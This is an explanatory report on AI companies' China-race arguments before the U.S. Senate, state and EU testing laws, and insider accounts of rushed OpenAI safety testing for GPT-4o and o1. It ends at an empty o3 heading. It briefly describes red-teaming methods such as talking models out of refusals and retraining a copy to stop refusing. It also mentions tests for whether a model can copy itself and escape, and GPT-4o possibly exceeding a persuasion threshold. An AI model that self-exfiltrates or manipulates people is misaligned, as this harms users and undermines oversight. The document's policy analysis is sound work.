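# AI companies' public arguments about China and insiders' accounts of rushed safety testing

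## How models are tested before release and what a law can require

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Before releasing a new model, a lab has its own staff and some outsiders check it for dangerous abilities and failures, which is called pre-release testing. No federal law in the United States requires this testing, and since 2023 politicians in Washington and several states have argued about whether to require it.

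Executives of AI companies often tell lawmakers that regulation could cost the United States its lead over China. Employees and contracted testers who describe a particular rushed test tend to blame another American company's launch, a funding round, or a release date that managers had already fixed. Most of these accounts concern OpenAI, and many of the people who gave them stayed anonymous. Whether the two groups contradict each other, and what follows for proposals to make testing compulsory, depends partly on what the tests are, who decides how long they last, and what a law would require.

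### What the testers do

Much of the work goes into tests for dangerous abilities. Testers pick a harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and build tasks that stand in for the steps towards it. They then have to get the model's best performance, because a low score after a half-hearted attempt is weak evidence about what a determined user could get out of the same model. Besides asking it questions, they give it tools, vary the instructions, let it run for hours, and sometimes retrain a copy so that it stops refusing.

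In red-teaming, hired experts play malicious or careless users and try to make the model misbehave, for instance by talking it out of its refusals. OpenAI (2024) said in a safety update for a summit in Seoul that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, which it launched that May. Some outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also run whole test programmes of their own. They depend on the lab for access, and the lab usually chooses how early they get it.

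After testing, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from several departments, reviews reports on the model's abilities and makes a recommendation. It works under the Preparedness Framework, the company's written plan for catastrophic risks. Company leadership makes the final decision, and the board of directors oversees that decision. Under the 2024 version of the framework, OpenAI would hold back a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards brought the score back down. The company has since rewritten the framework, and other labs have their own plans.

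All this takes time partly because people do much of the work. For GPT-4o, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried in 2024, OpenAI's testers booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch date so that they could start as soon as they had the model. Some steps also have to wait for others. If a test finds a problem, engineers retrain the model or add a filter. The testers should then test again, because a fix in one place can cause a failure in another, so the schedule needs to leave time for a second round.

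People senior to the testers usually set the release date. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch in May, and the testing team warned the Safety Advisory Group in advance that it would have limited time with the results. Taken with OpenAI's own description of its process, this shows an awkward arrangement in which the people who set release dates also decide whether test results justify missing one. This evidence covers one company in 2024, and its practices may have changed. In November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both spokespeople described intentions, and neither committed their company to a specific number of days.

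### Rushed testing, and testing an earlier version

Rushed testing is testing that gets less time than the testers asked for, or much less than earlier models received. This definition concerns only time, so a rushed test can still be adequate. Employees complained about the single week that OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4o, but a member of the testing team called it sufficient. A lab could also spend three months on the wrong tests. Outsiders can seldom judge the quality of a test they never saw, but they can count the days it took, which is probably why so much of the argument is about time.

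One legitimate way for labs to save time is to start testing before the model is finished. Labs store copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and testers can work on one while training continues. They can then do the slow work (recruiting experts, building tasks, learning how the model responds) during development. OpenAI said in its 2024 update that it did a version of this, using what red-teamers had learned to build evaluations around the weaknesses of earlier checkpoints in order to better understand later ones. An earlier version can also serve as a fallback. OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the evaluations of GPT-4o turned up anything alarming, they would launch an older iteration that the team had already tested.

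A test result applies only to the version tested. Late training can add abilities, for example if a lab spends the last weeks training a model to program or to reason for longer. The finished product may also come with a web browser or other tools that the tested checkpoint lacked. But if the lab trains the model to refuse harmful requests only at the end, the checkpoint will look less safe than the model that customers get. A sensible compromise is to run the long tests on the checkpoint and repeat a shorter set on the final model. Someone must still judge whether the final model has changed enough to need more than the short set, and must do so in the last days before launch, when delay is most expensive.

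### Five things a law could order

People call any legal duty to test a model before release a "testing mandate," but these duties affect release dates very differently.

The mildest legal requirement is to publish a safety plan. The company writes down which risks it looks for, how it looks for them and how it will respond to what it finds. Writing the plan takes staff time, but it doesn't delay a model's release unless the company promises a delay in the plan.

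A law can go further by requiring companies to run tests, not just describe them. But if it doesn't specify how long the tests must last, a company in a hurry can comply in a week.

A minimum testing period would require at least a set number of days between, for example, evaluators receiving a model and customers receiving it. Of the five forms, it addresses hurry most directly, but it is crude. The right number of days for a wholly new model is surely too long for a small update, and companies and regulators would fight over when the period starts. If testing a checkpoint counts, a company can use up the whole period before the final model exists, but if it doesn't count, the law discourages early testing, which is better practice.

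In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised or what the law requires. These audits tend to be annual, so they cover past releases. They can deter a lab from skipping its own procedures, but they do not delay a launch.

Prior approval, the strictest form, bars a company from releasing a model until a government body permits it, much as a drug maker must wait for a regulator before selling a new medicine. The delay then depends on how fast the regulator works as well as how fast the company tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned senators against prior approval in 2025.

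### Where the existing laws and pledges fall

As of December 2026, none of the main American laws and pledges, and none of the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, sets a minimum testing time or requires approval before release. They contain some mixture of the other three forms.

| Law or pledge | Status in December 2026 | Published safety plan | Testing | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
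| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | No | Promised | Outside testing promised |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Required | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | As the company's own plan provides | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes | As the company's own plan provides | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, plan and audit from 2028 | Yes | As the company's own plan provides | Yes, yearly |
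| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | No | Required | No |
| White House order, June 2026 | Voluntary | No | Government access for up to 30 days | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No | Promised | Promised |

In 2023 more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models and that some of the testing would be independent. The White House said the pledge would last until similar regulation came into force. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, complained to the Washington Post in 2024 of "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

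California came closest to imposing a real duty to test. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable mass harm. It would have forbidden release if the risk was unreasonable and required a yearly audit. But developers would have made the assessment themselves, and the bill set no fixed period for it and did not require an official's permission for release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a working group, whose report shaped the successor, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it uses transparency to ensure safety.

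New York and Illinois have copied much of California's SB 53. The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous abilities, uses third parties, and reviews the results before deciding to deploy. Before or at release, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

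The law binds a company to the promises in its framework. If a lab promised to test every model for six weeks, California could enforce that. But the law doesn't require a lab to make such a promise, and the required summary need not include how long the tests took. The framework is also easy to change, since a company has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version with a justification. On a plain reading, a lab could cut its testing time, release a model, and publish its reasons some weeks later, though having to justify the change publicly is still of some value. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law also extends protections for whistleblowers, which may eventually lead some people to describe hurried tests under their own names.

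New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a framework and produce a report before or at release, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state has also founded a centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced models and help officials review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes these roles but doesn't mention a power to stop a release.

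Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets fairly strict terms for the auditor, who may have no financial interest in the company, must see unredacted documents, and may not take a fee that depends on the findings. But the auditors check a lab against the standards it set for itself, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a lab can pass after testing a model for one week if its framework allows that. The audits and frameworks start only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI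 Safety Law* (2026).

From January 2027, an Illinois clause bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. This is a little like a permit, but the clause registers the company and does not require each new model to wait for official approval.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to test them. This includes adversarial testing, the Act's term for something close to red-teaming. Providers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the market. Providers must notify the Commission that they have such a model, but they can release it without waiting for a reply.

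At the federal level, the United States has only voluntary arrangements. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to certain models, chosen for their hacking abilities, "for a period of up to 30 days" before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offers three days still complies. A clause in the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

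President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not a law and does not prescribe a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

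Congress may change what the law requires in 2027. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on the dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she has not released the new text. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. This power would apply to models already on offer, unlike a requirement for approval before release.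 The bill's author, Representative Ted Lieu, is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. It is not yet known whether his draft will specify how long a test must last.

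## What executives tell policymakers about China

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee questioned four technology executives at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Two were Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models. The others were Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre operator CoreWeave. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the whole session with light edits.

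Before any witness spoke, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He described a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". He also criticised colleagues who wanted a testing regime to guard against discrimination by AI, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism.

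### The question about prior approval

Cruz described SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before, as "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration", referring to the state office that registers cars. He then asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

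Cruz's question was loaded. SB 1047 would not have made developers wait for an official's permission, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't either, so neither of his examples included the process he was asking about. He had also already called that process heavy-handed, so we don't know what Altman would have said about a quick and narrow approval.

Altman's explanation covered more than approval. He said that nobody can make the best AI models without computing infrastructure, algorithms and data. He warned that things could "fall apart" if rules about training data were uncompetitive or if chips weren't manufactured in the United States. If rules stopped American companies from building what people want, he said, customers would use "a better product made from somebody else". He didn't say how long an approval would take or how much of the American lead it would use up. As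 he gave it, the argument counts against almost any rule that delays a company, so it doesn't much help a legislator decide which delays are worth accepting.

Su said she agreed with Altman. Smith warned against "these pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", saying they would slow innovation. Intrator objected instead to a patchwork of regulations, a complaint that would not apply to a single national approval process.

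Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, then said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said. He thought policy could easily go too far, and said he had grown more afraid of this as he "learned more about how the world works". He told Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, that a risk-based approach to regulation made a lot of sense.

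No senator asked Altman whether a law should require labs to test their models, or to test them for a minimum period, without also requiring permission to release them. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, came closest, but he asked only about voluntary evaluations by outsiders. Altman replied that external testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Asked whether the United States needed its standards agency, NIST, to set standards for AI, he said he didn't think so, though it could help. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman was nervous about standards that came too early and wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". These answers suggest that he would be wary of a minimum testing period, but he did not reject one.

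Some accounts of the hearing make Altman's answer broader than it was. In the summary above the transcript, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman had called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. But a lab can vet a model without needing a government's permission to release it, and OpenAI already does. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* reported more narrowly that he thought requiring prior government approval would be disastrous. The hearing is good evidence that Altman opposed the strictest form of mandate, but it offers little evidence of his views on audits, published plans or a required number of days for testing.

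### How far ahead, and ahead in what

Just before he raised prior approval, Cruz asked who was winning and how close China was. Altman said that American companies, including OpenAI and Google, had the best models in the world. He said it was hard to know how far ahead they were, "but I would say not a huge amount of time". Su said that the United States led in chips but that China was "certainly catching up", because engineers who lack the best chips find other ways to get things done. Smith said the United States had "a lead today in what is a close race".

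Two Republican senators estimated how far China was behind. Eric Schmitt of Missouri suggested that Chinese language models were perhaps two to six months behind and Chinese chips a couple of years behind. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said the lead was shrinking to about six months. Neither named a source, and Altman didn't confirm or correct their estimates. The difference matters because a month of extra testing would be half of a two-month lead but a sixth of a six-month one.

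Smith also said the race would be decided by "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". By his figures, 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, 18 per cent in China and 78 per cent elsewhere. He cited Huawei, the Chinese company that sold many countries their 5G networks, as an example of how difficult it is to supplant whoever arrives first. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked Altman whether this was the right way to see the race. Altman answered that chips, models and applications were heavily interrelated and that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning all three together.

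If the goal is adoption, a slower launch could matter even when the American model is still better, because a foreign customer might sign with a Chinese supplier in the meantime. But Smith also told the senators that American leadership depended on sustaining the trust of the rest of the world. A country choosing a supplier for its hospitals or tax office may well prefer one whose models have been tested. His definition therefore supports speed in some cases and testing in others, and he did not say how to weigh one against the other.

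Altman's most concrete evidence that rules delay releases came from Europe. He told Schmitt that OpenAI staff had an "in joke" about announcing a great new product that was not available in the EU and a handful of other places, "because they have this long process before a model can go out". He said that falling "some number of months behind" was extremely painful for users. He did not name the rules he had in mind. They can't have been the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply only that August, three months after the hearing. Lummis later blamed the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, for limiting European access to the best models. In Altman's example, European customers waited for a product that OpenAI had already launched elsewhere. Such a delay reduces the company's sales in one region but does not put its research behind anyone else's.

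### Who brought up China

Altman never uses the word "China" in the transcript, but it must have been clear to everyone in the room which rival he meant. He mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek and answered several questions in which senators named the country. When Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, asked the witnesses whether America needed to win against China, Sullivan noted that everybody was nodding.

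In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) asked for "concrete steps" to ensure that an American-led AI built on democratic values "prevails over an authoritarian one". He did not say whose authoritarian AI he meant, and he did not mention prior approval, state laws or testing rules. The steps he described involved data centres, chips, energy and OpenAI for Countries, a programme under which foreign governments would build data centres with OpenAI's help and invest in its American ones. Cruz introduced the link between China and approval rules in a question. Altman readily accepted it, but his statement suggests he had not come to Washington to argue for it.

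Altman was also fairly relaxed about DeepSeek. When Cruz asked how big a deal the company had been, he answered, "Not a huge deal." He said DeepSeek had made a good open-source model and its app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. It would be bad, he added, if the app looked likely to become the default instead of ChatGPT and its American rivals, but this was not happening. A few minutes earlier, Cruz had asked whether ChatGPT would replace Google as the main search engine, and Altman had called Google "a ferocious competitor" with a strong AI team and a lot of infrastructure. The two questions were different, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it does show that even at a hearing about China he could speak of a domestic rival as the more formidable business opponent.

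### Altman's support for licensing in 2023

Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for something close to what he now called disastrous. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, covers a subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. He also said that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it.

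John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts to audit whether the model met the standards. He left open details such as whether the agency would clear each model or only license the company. But requiring developers to hold a licence and their models to pass set tests before deployment is prior approval, or something very close to it.

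At the same hearing, Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, told Altman that any scheme would fail "if you don't do something about the China part of it". Altman answered that there had to be some set of controls with "global effect", though not necessarily a world organisation to run them. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he also said that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global". In 2023, then, Altman treated foreign development of AI as a reason to extend controls abroad, and two years later he also agreed with Cruz that Chinese competition was a reason to avoid controls at home.

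One could try to reconcile the two positions by noting that the 2023 proposal covered only very powerful models. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across many fields, and not for what models could do at the time. He wanted to spare small companies, researchers and open-source developers. Licensing a few future systems is less burdensome than the process Cruz described.

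But Altman's own forecast weakens this defence. In his written testimony in 2025, he said he was confident that AGI would arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If licensing becomes necessary as AGI approaches, the case for it should have grown stronger between the two hearings. He did not mention the threshold in his reply to Cruz, and he offered no lighter scheme for the most powerful systems.

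There are other possible explanations, which are hard to separate. Tech Brew pointed to the change of party in power and to a general decline in talk of danger after DeepSeek's success. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that OpenAI itself had changed, with half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks gone by the previous summer and nearly a fifth of the company now working in sales. Altman's own explanation was his remark to Schatz about learning how the world works. He may have been sincere on both occasions, but these explanations make it unwise to treat his 2025 answer as a settled technical judgement about how burdensome testing is.

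### An article and a letter in 2024

Altman had already built a public argument around authoritarian rivals in the summer between the two hearings. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024, he described a strategic choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread the technology's benefits and an authoritarian one in which countries or groups that "don't share our values" rely on it to entrench themselves and become stronger (quoted in Losey, *The Future of AI*, 2024).

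Altman named countries in this article, which he did not do in his Senate statement the next year. Fudzilla's *Democratic AI needs to be ready for Authoritarian AI* (2024) reports that he cited Vladimir Putin's remark about the winner of the race ruling the world, and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four proposals, all of which give governments more to do: stronger security measures, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade diplomacy for AI, and new models for global norms. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained in an interview about the article that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants", and he wanted state governments to act with more urgency too.

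The article is probably best read as a request for partnership, in which the government helps with power stations, security and diplomacy while the companies build the models. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, however, described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, to oppose his bill. The company said it supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned of "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* adds that the letter also raised national security.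 Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) paraphrased Kwon as arguing that only a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over rivals such as China. He also feared the bill would drive talent out of California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. If he was right, OpenAI's letter addressed which level of government should regulate, not the merits of testing. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so insisting on federal rules only in August 2024 meant, in practice, choosing to have no legal duty to test for the time being. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred a national law while knowing this.

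### What the companies wanted

Once the statements are sorted by the policy at stake, testing turns out to occupy a small part of them.

| Policy | What the executives asked for | How the foreign rival came in |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rules | No prior approval | Customers would move to products from less restricted companies |
| State laws | One light federal framework | Fifty sets of rules would slow American companies |
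| Infrastructure | Faster permits, more electricity, more chip factories | China builds power stations quickly |
| Training data | Rules no stricter than those abroad | Foreign developers could train on more |
| Chip exports | Easier sales to friendly countries, with limits on China | Countries that can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones |

Infrastructure took up far more of the 2025 hearing than testing did. Intrator, who unlike Altman named China in his opening statement, said it was spending heavily to strengthen its position, and asked for faster permits, abundant energy and stable policy. Smith told the senators never to underestimate how fast China could build power plants. When Sullivan asked what the companies needed most, Altman began with data centres, power and chips, and said that if the United States got those wrong, he didn't think anything else could help.

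Smith also gave the hearing's most precise figure for a regulatory delay, which concerned wetlands permits rather than AI safety. He said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for a data centre in six to nine months, but the federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. Oddly, no witness offered a comparable estimate for prior approval, the rule they described in the strongest language.

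The witnesses agreed almost completely on state laws. Lummis asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do to American competitiveness. He thought it would be "quite bad", because he could not imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation at a time when slowing down was in nobody's interest. None of the others disagreed. At the end Cruz asked whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for comprehensive state laws or some other way of letting federal rules override them. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great. Smith wanted the federal government to be able to lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". He had warned against pre-approval an hour or two earlier, but he could accept a federal role in reviewing models before release. Perhaps he meant voluntary reviews,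 or reviews without a veto, but either way he did not object to government involvement in testing as such.

Altman briefly raised training data, telling Cruz that American rules on what companies may train on had to be competitive with the rest of the world. He later asked Sullivan for "fair footing". Authors, musicians and newspapers oppose the companies in this copyright dispute. Schatz objected that the data is other people's intellectual property and that companies have "got to pay people for their knowledge". The payments at issue would go from some Americans to others, though citing a foreign rival makes the companies' position sound like a matter of national interest.

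The witnesses cited competition with China as a reason both to sell more chips to most of the world and to keep restricting sales to China, which is the clearest example of how flexible the argument is. The Biden administration had written what the witnesses called the diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. All four witnesses were glad, or at least content, that the Trump administration planned to drop it. Smith said the rule's caps had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't count on American suppliers. Su, whose company sells chips, thought these customers would buy whatever else was available, including Chinese technology. But the witnesses wanted some controls to stay. Smith asked for safeguards to keep the Chinese military away from advanced chips and models in any country's data centres, and Altman summed up the aim as "winning diffusion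 instead of stopping diffusion".

These requests are compatible, and someone who worries about China could reasonably support them all. But because executives cite China to argue for looser rules on models, public help with power stations and continued controls on chips, a mention of China is very little help to a legislator judging whether a given policy is sound. It also does little to explain why a lab hurries a particular release, which no senator at the 2025 hearing asked about. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, with Microsoft a distant second, and other frontier labs may have emphasized different policies.

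### The change in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company had called for mandatory national regulation. This is consistent with OpenAI's statements to California in 2024 and the Senate in 2025, when it wanted one federal framework in place of many state ones. Mandatory rules are harder to reconcile with the light touch that Altman had praised, though much depends on what the rules would contain. They would bind American labs even if China had not adopted its own.

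Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026): outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Any agreement with China would belong to the third step. Because coordination within the industry is a separate step, Amodei's proposal allows American labs to begin slowing down before such an agreement exists, which the race-based argument rules out. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

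Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join them. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He gave the example of Meta's unilateral decision to delay its Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

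## What insiders say caused the hurry in five cases at OpenAI

Between 2024 and 2026, reporters published explanations from people inside OpenAI of why the company hurried five releases or groups of models. Nearly all of these people stayed anonymous. Some complained that a test was too short, others that a launch came too early or that executives dismissed a warning. It therefore helps to separate the number of testing days, where anyone gave one, from the reason for the release date.

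### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three anonymous people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests, which took one week, to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, according to the Post's report in the Sun Journal.

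These people blamed the date their leaders had set and did not name a rival. That October, Fortune gave a reason for the date. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. According to one of their sources, the teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not move.

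Fortune wrote that the deadline was "largely dictated" by Google, which was to open its developer conference on 14 May. The magazine's sources said OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features there and wanted to draw attention away from it. OpenAI scheduled its own live launch for 13 May. The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of this timeline earlier, and Fortune says several sources confirmed them independently.

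The sources who said one week and those who said nine days may have counted different things, perhaps only the tests under the framework in one case and all the safety work in the other. Either way, this was rushed testing as defined earlier, because the testers asked for more time and didn't get it.

The two explanations are also compatible, since leaders can set a date because of Google. But the evidence that Google influenced the date is somewhat weaker, because everyone on a testing team knows the deadline but only a few people know why an executive chose it. The launch the day before the conference supports the account given by Fortune's sources, but it doesn't prove that the conference was the main reason.

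Google's conference also explains only when the testing had to end. The start depended on when OpenAI's engineers handed over the model, and the testers had rehearsed so that they could begin at once. If the engineers had finished two weeks earlier, the testers would have had about three weeks before the same deadline. Neither report explains why the model arrived when it did, so Google's conference only partly explains the rush.

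A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that he had seen the problem coming. In April, he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed to launch an older version if tests of the new one produced alarming results. This safeguard counts against any suggestion that the leaders would have released the new version whatever the tests found. But it also meant that, after an alarming result, the launch would still have gone ahead on 13 May with the older model.

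According to Fortune, the testers had not entirely finished or verified their work by launch day, though their preliminary judgement was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, which is a model's ability to change people's minds or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and its rules would have barred the release if the rating had been "high". The company replied that a flaw in the later tests caused the higher scores. Outsiders can't settle who was right. Even if OpenAI was right, its staff were arguing over a safety rating after the public had the model, and longer testing might have let them have that argument before release.

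OpenAI rejected Fortune's account of the deadline. It said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model, that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process", and that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. It had been more candid earlier with the Post, when Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said it had committed to allowing more time in future. Even the preparedness representative, who defended the tests, called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." It is hard to see why the testers would have been short of time if readiness alone had set the date.

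Some former employees described the same pressure under their own names. William Saunders, a research engineer, told a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so he was presumably describing earlier products, which suggests that the problem began before Google's conference. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term control of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither man blamed a competitor in the remarks the Post quotes.

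### o1, September 2024

The same Fortune article contains the only detailed account of the hurry over o1, a model OpenAI built to do better at reasoning, logic and mathematics. The company unveiled it on 12 September 2024 in two limited versions, a "preview" and a "mini". One anonymous source said Altman had pushed to release it as a product almost as soon as training ended, largely because he was eager to show potential investors that OpenAI still had more capable models than its competitors. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion.

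The source did not give the number of testing days. Kahn and colleagues introduce both launches as cases of rushed testing, but their details about o1 mostly concern the decision to launch. Some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Many of the teams under Murati thought nobody had yet shaped it into a product, but their superiors overruled them. On 1 October, almost three weeks after the launch, the "post-training" team was still working on o1. This team adjusts a trained model to make its answers more helpful and safer, and it normally finishes before launch.

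If engineers were still changing how o1 responded in October, some of what testers had learned by September was going out of date. The changes may well have made the model safer, but users had the less refined version in the meantime.

The evidence for this case is the weakest of the five because it depends on one person's reading of Altman's motives. OpenAI was seeking investors when the model came out, which fits that reading but is also consistent with Altman thinking that o1 was good and that a preview was the right way to learn from users. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote publicly about "a fierce conflict" during the model's development, but it was over computing power, not tests.

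OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. They answered the charge that the model was not safe enough, but not the charge about investors. That charge could be true even if their statement is, since a company can test a model properly and still choose the release date to suit a funding round.

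How far the funding round counts as domestic rivalry is a matter of judgement. Investors compare labs with one another, and the source said that Altman wanted to look better than the competition, but didn't name the competitors. Investors considering OpenAI in 2024 probably compared it mostly with other American companies, but this is an assumption.

### o3, April 2025

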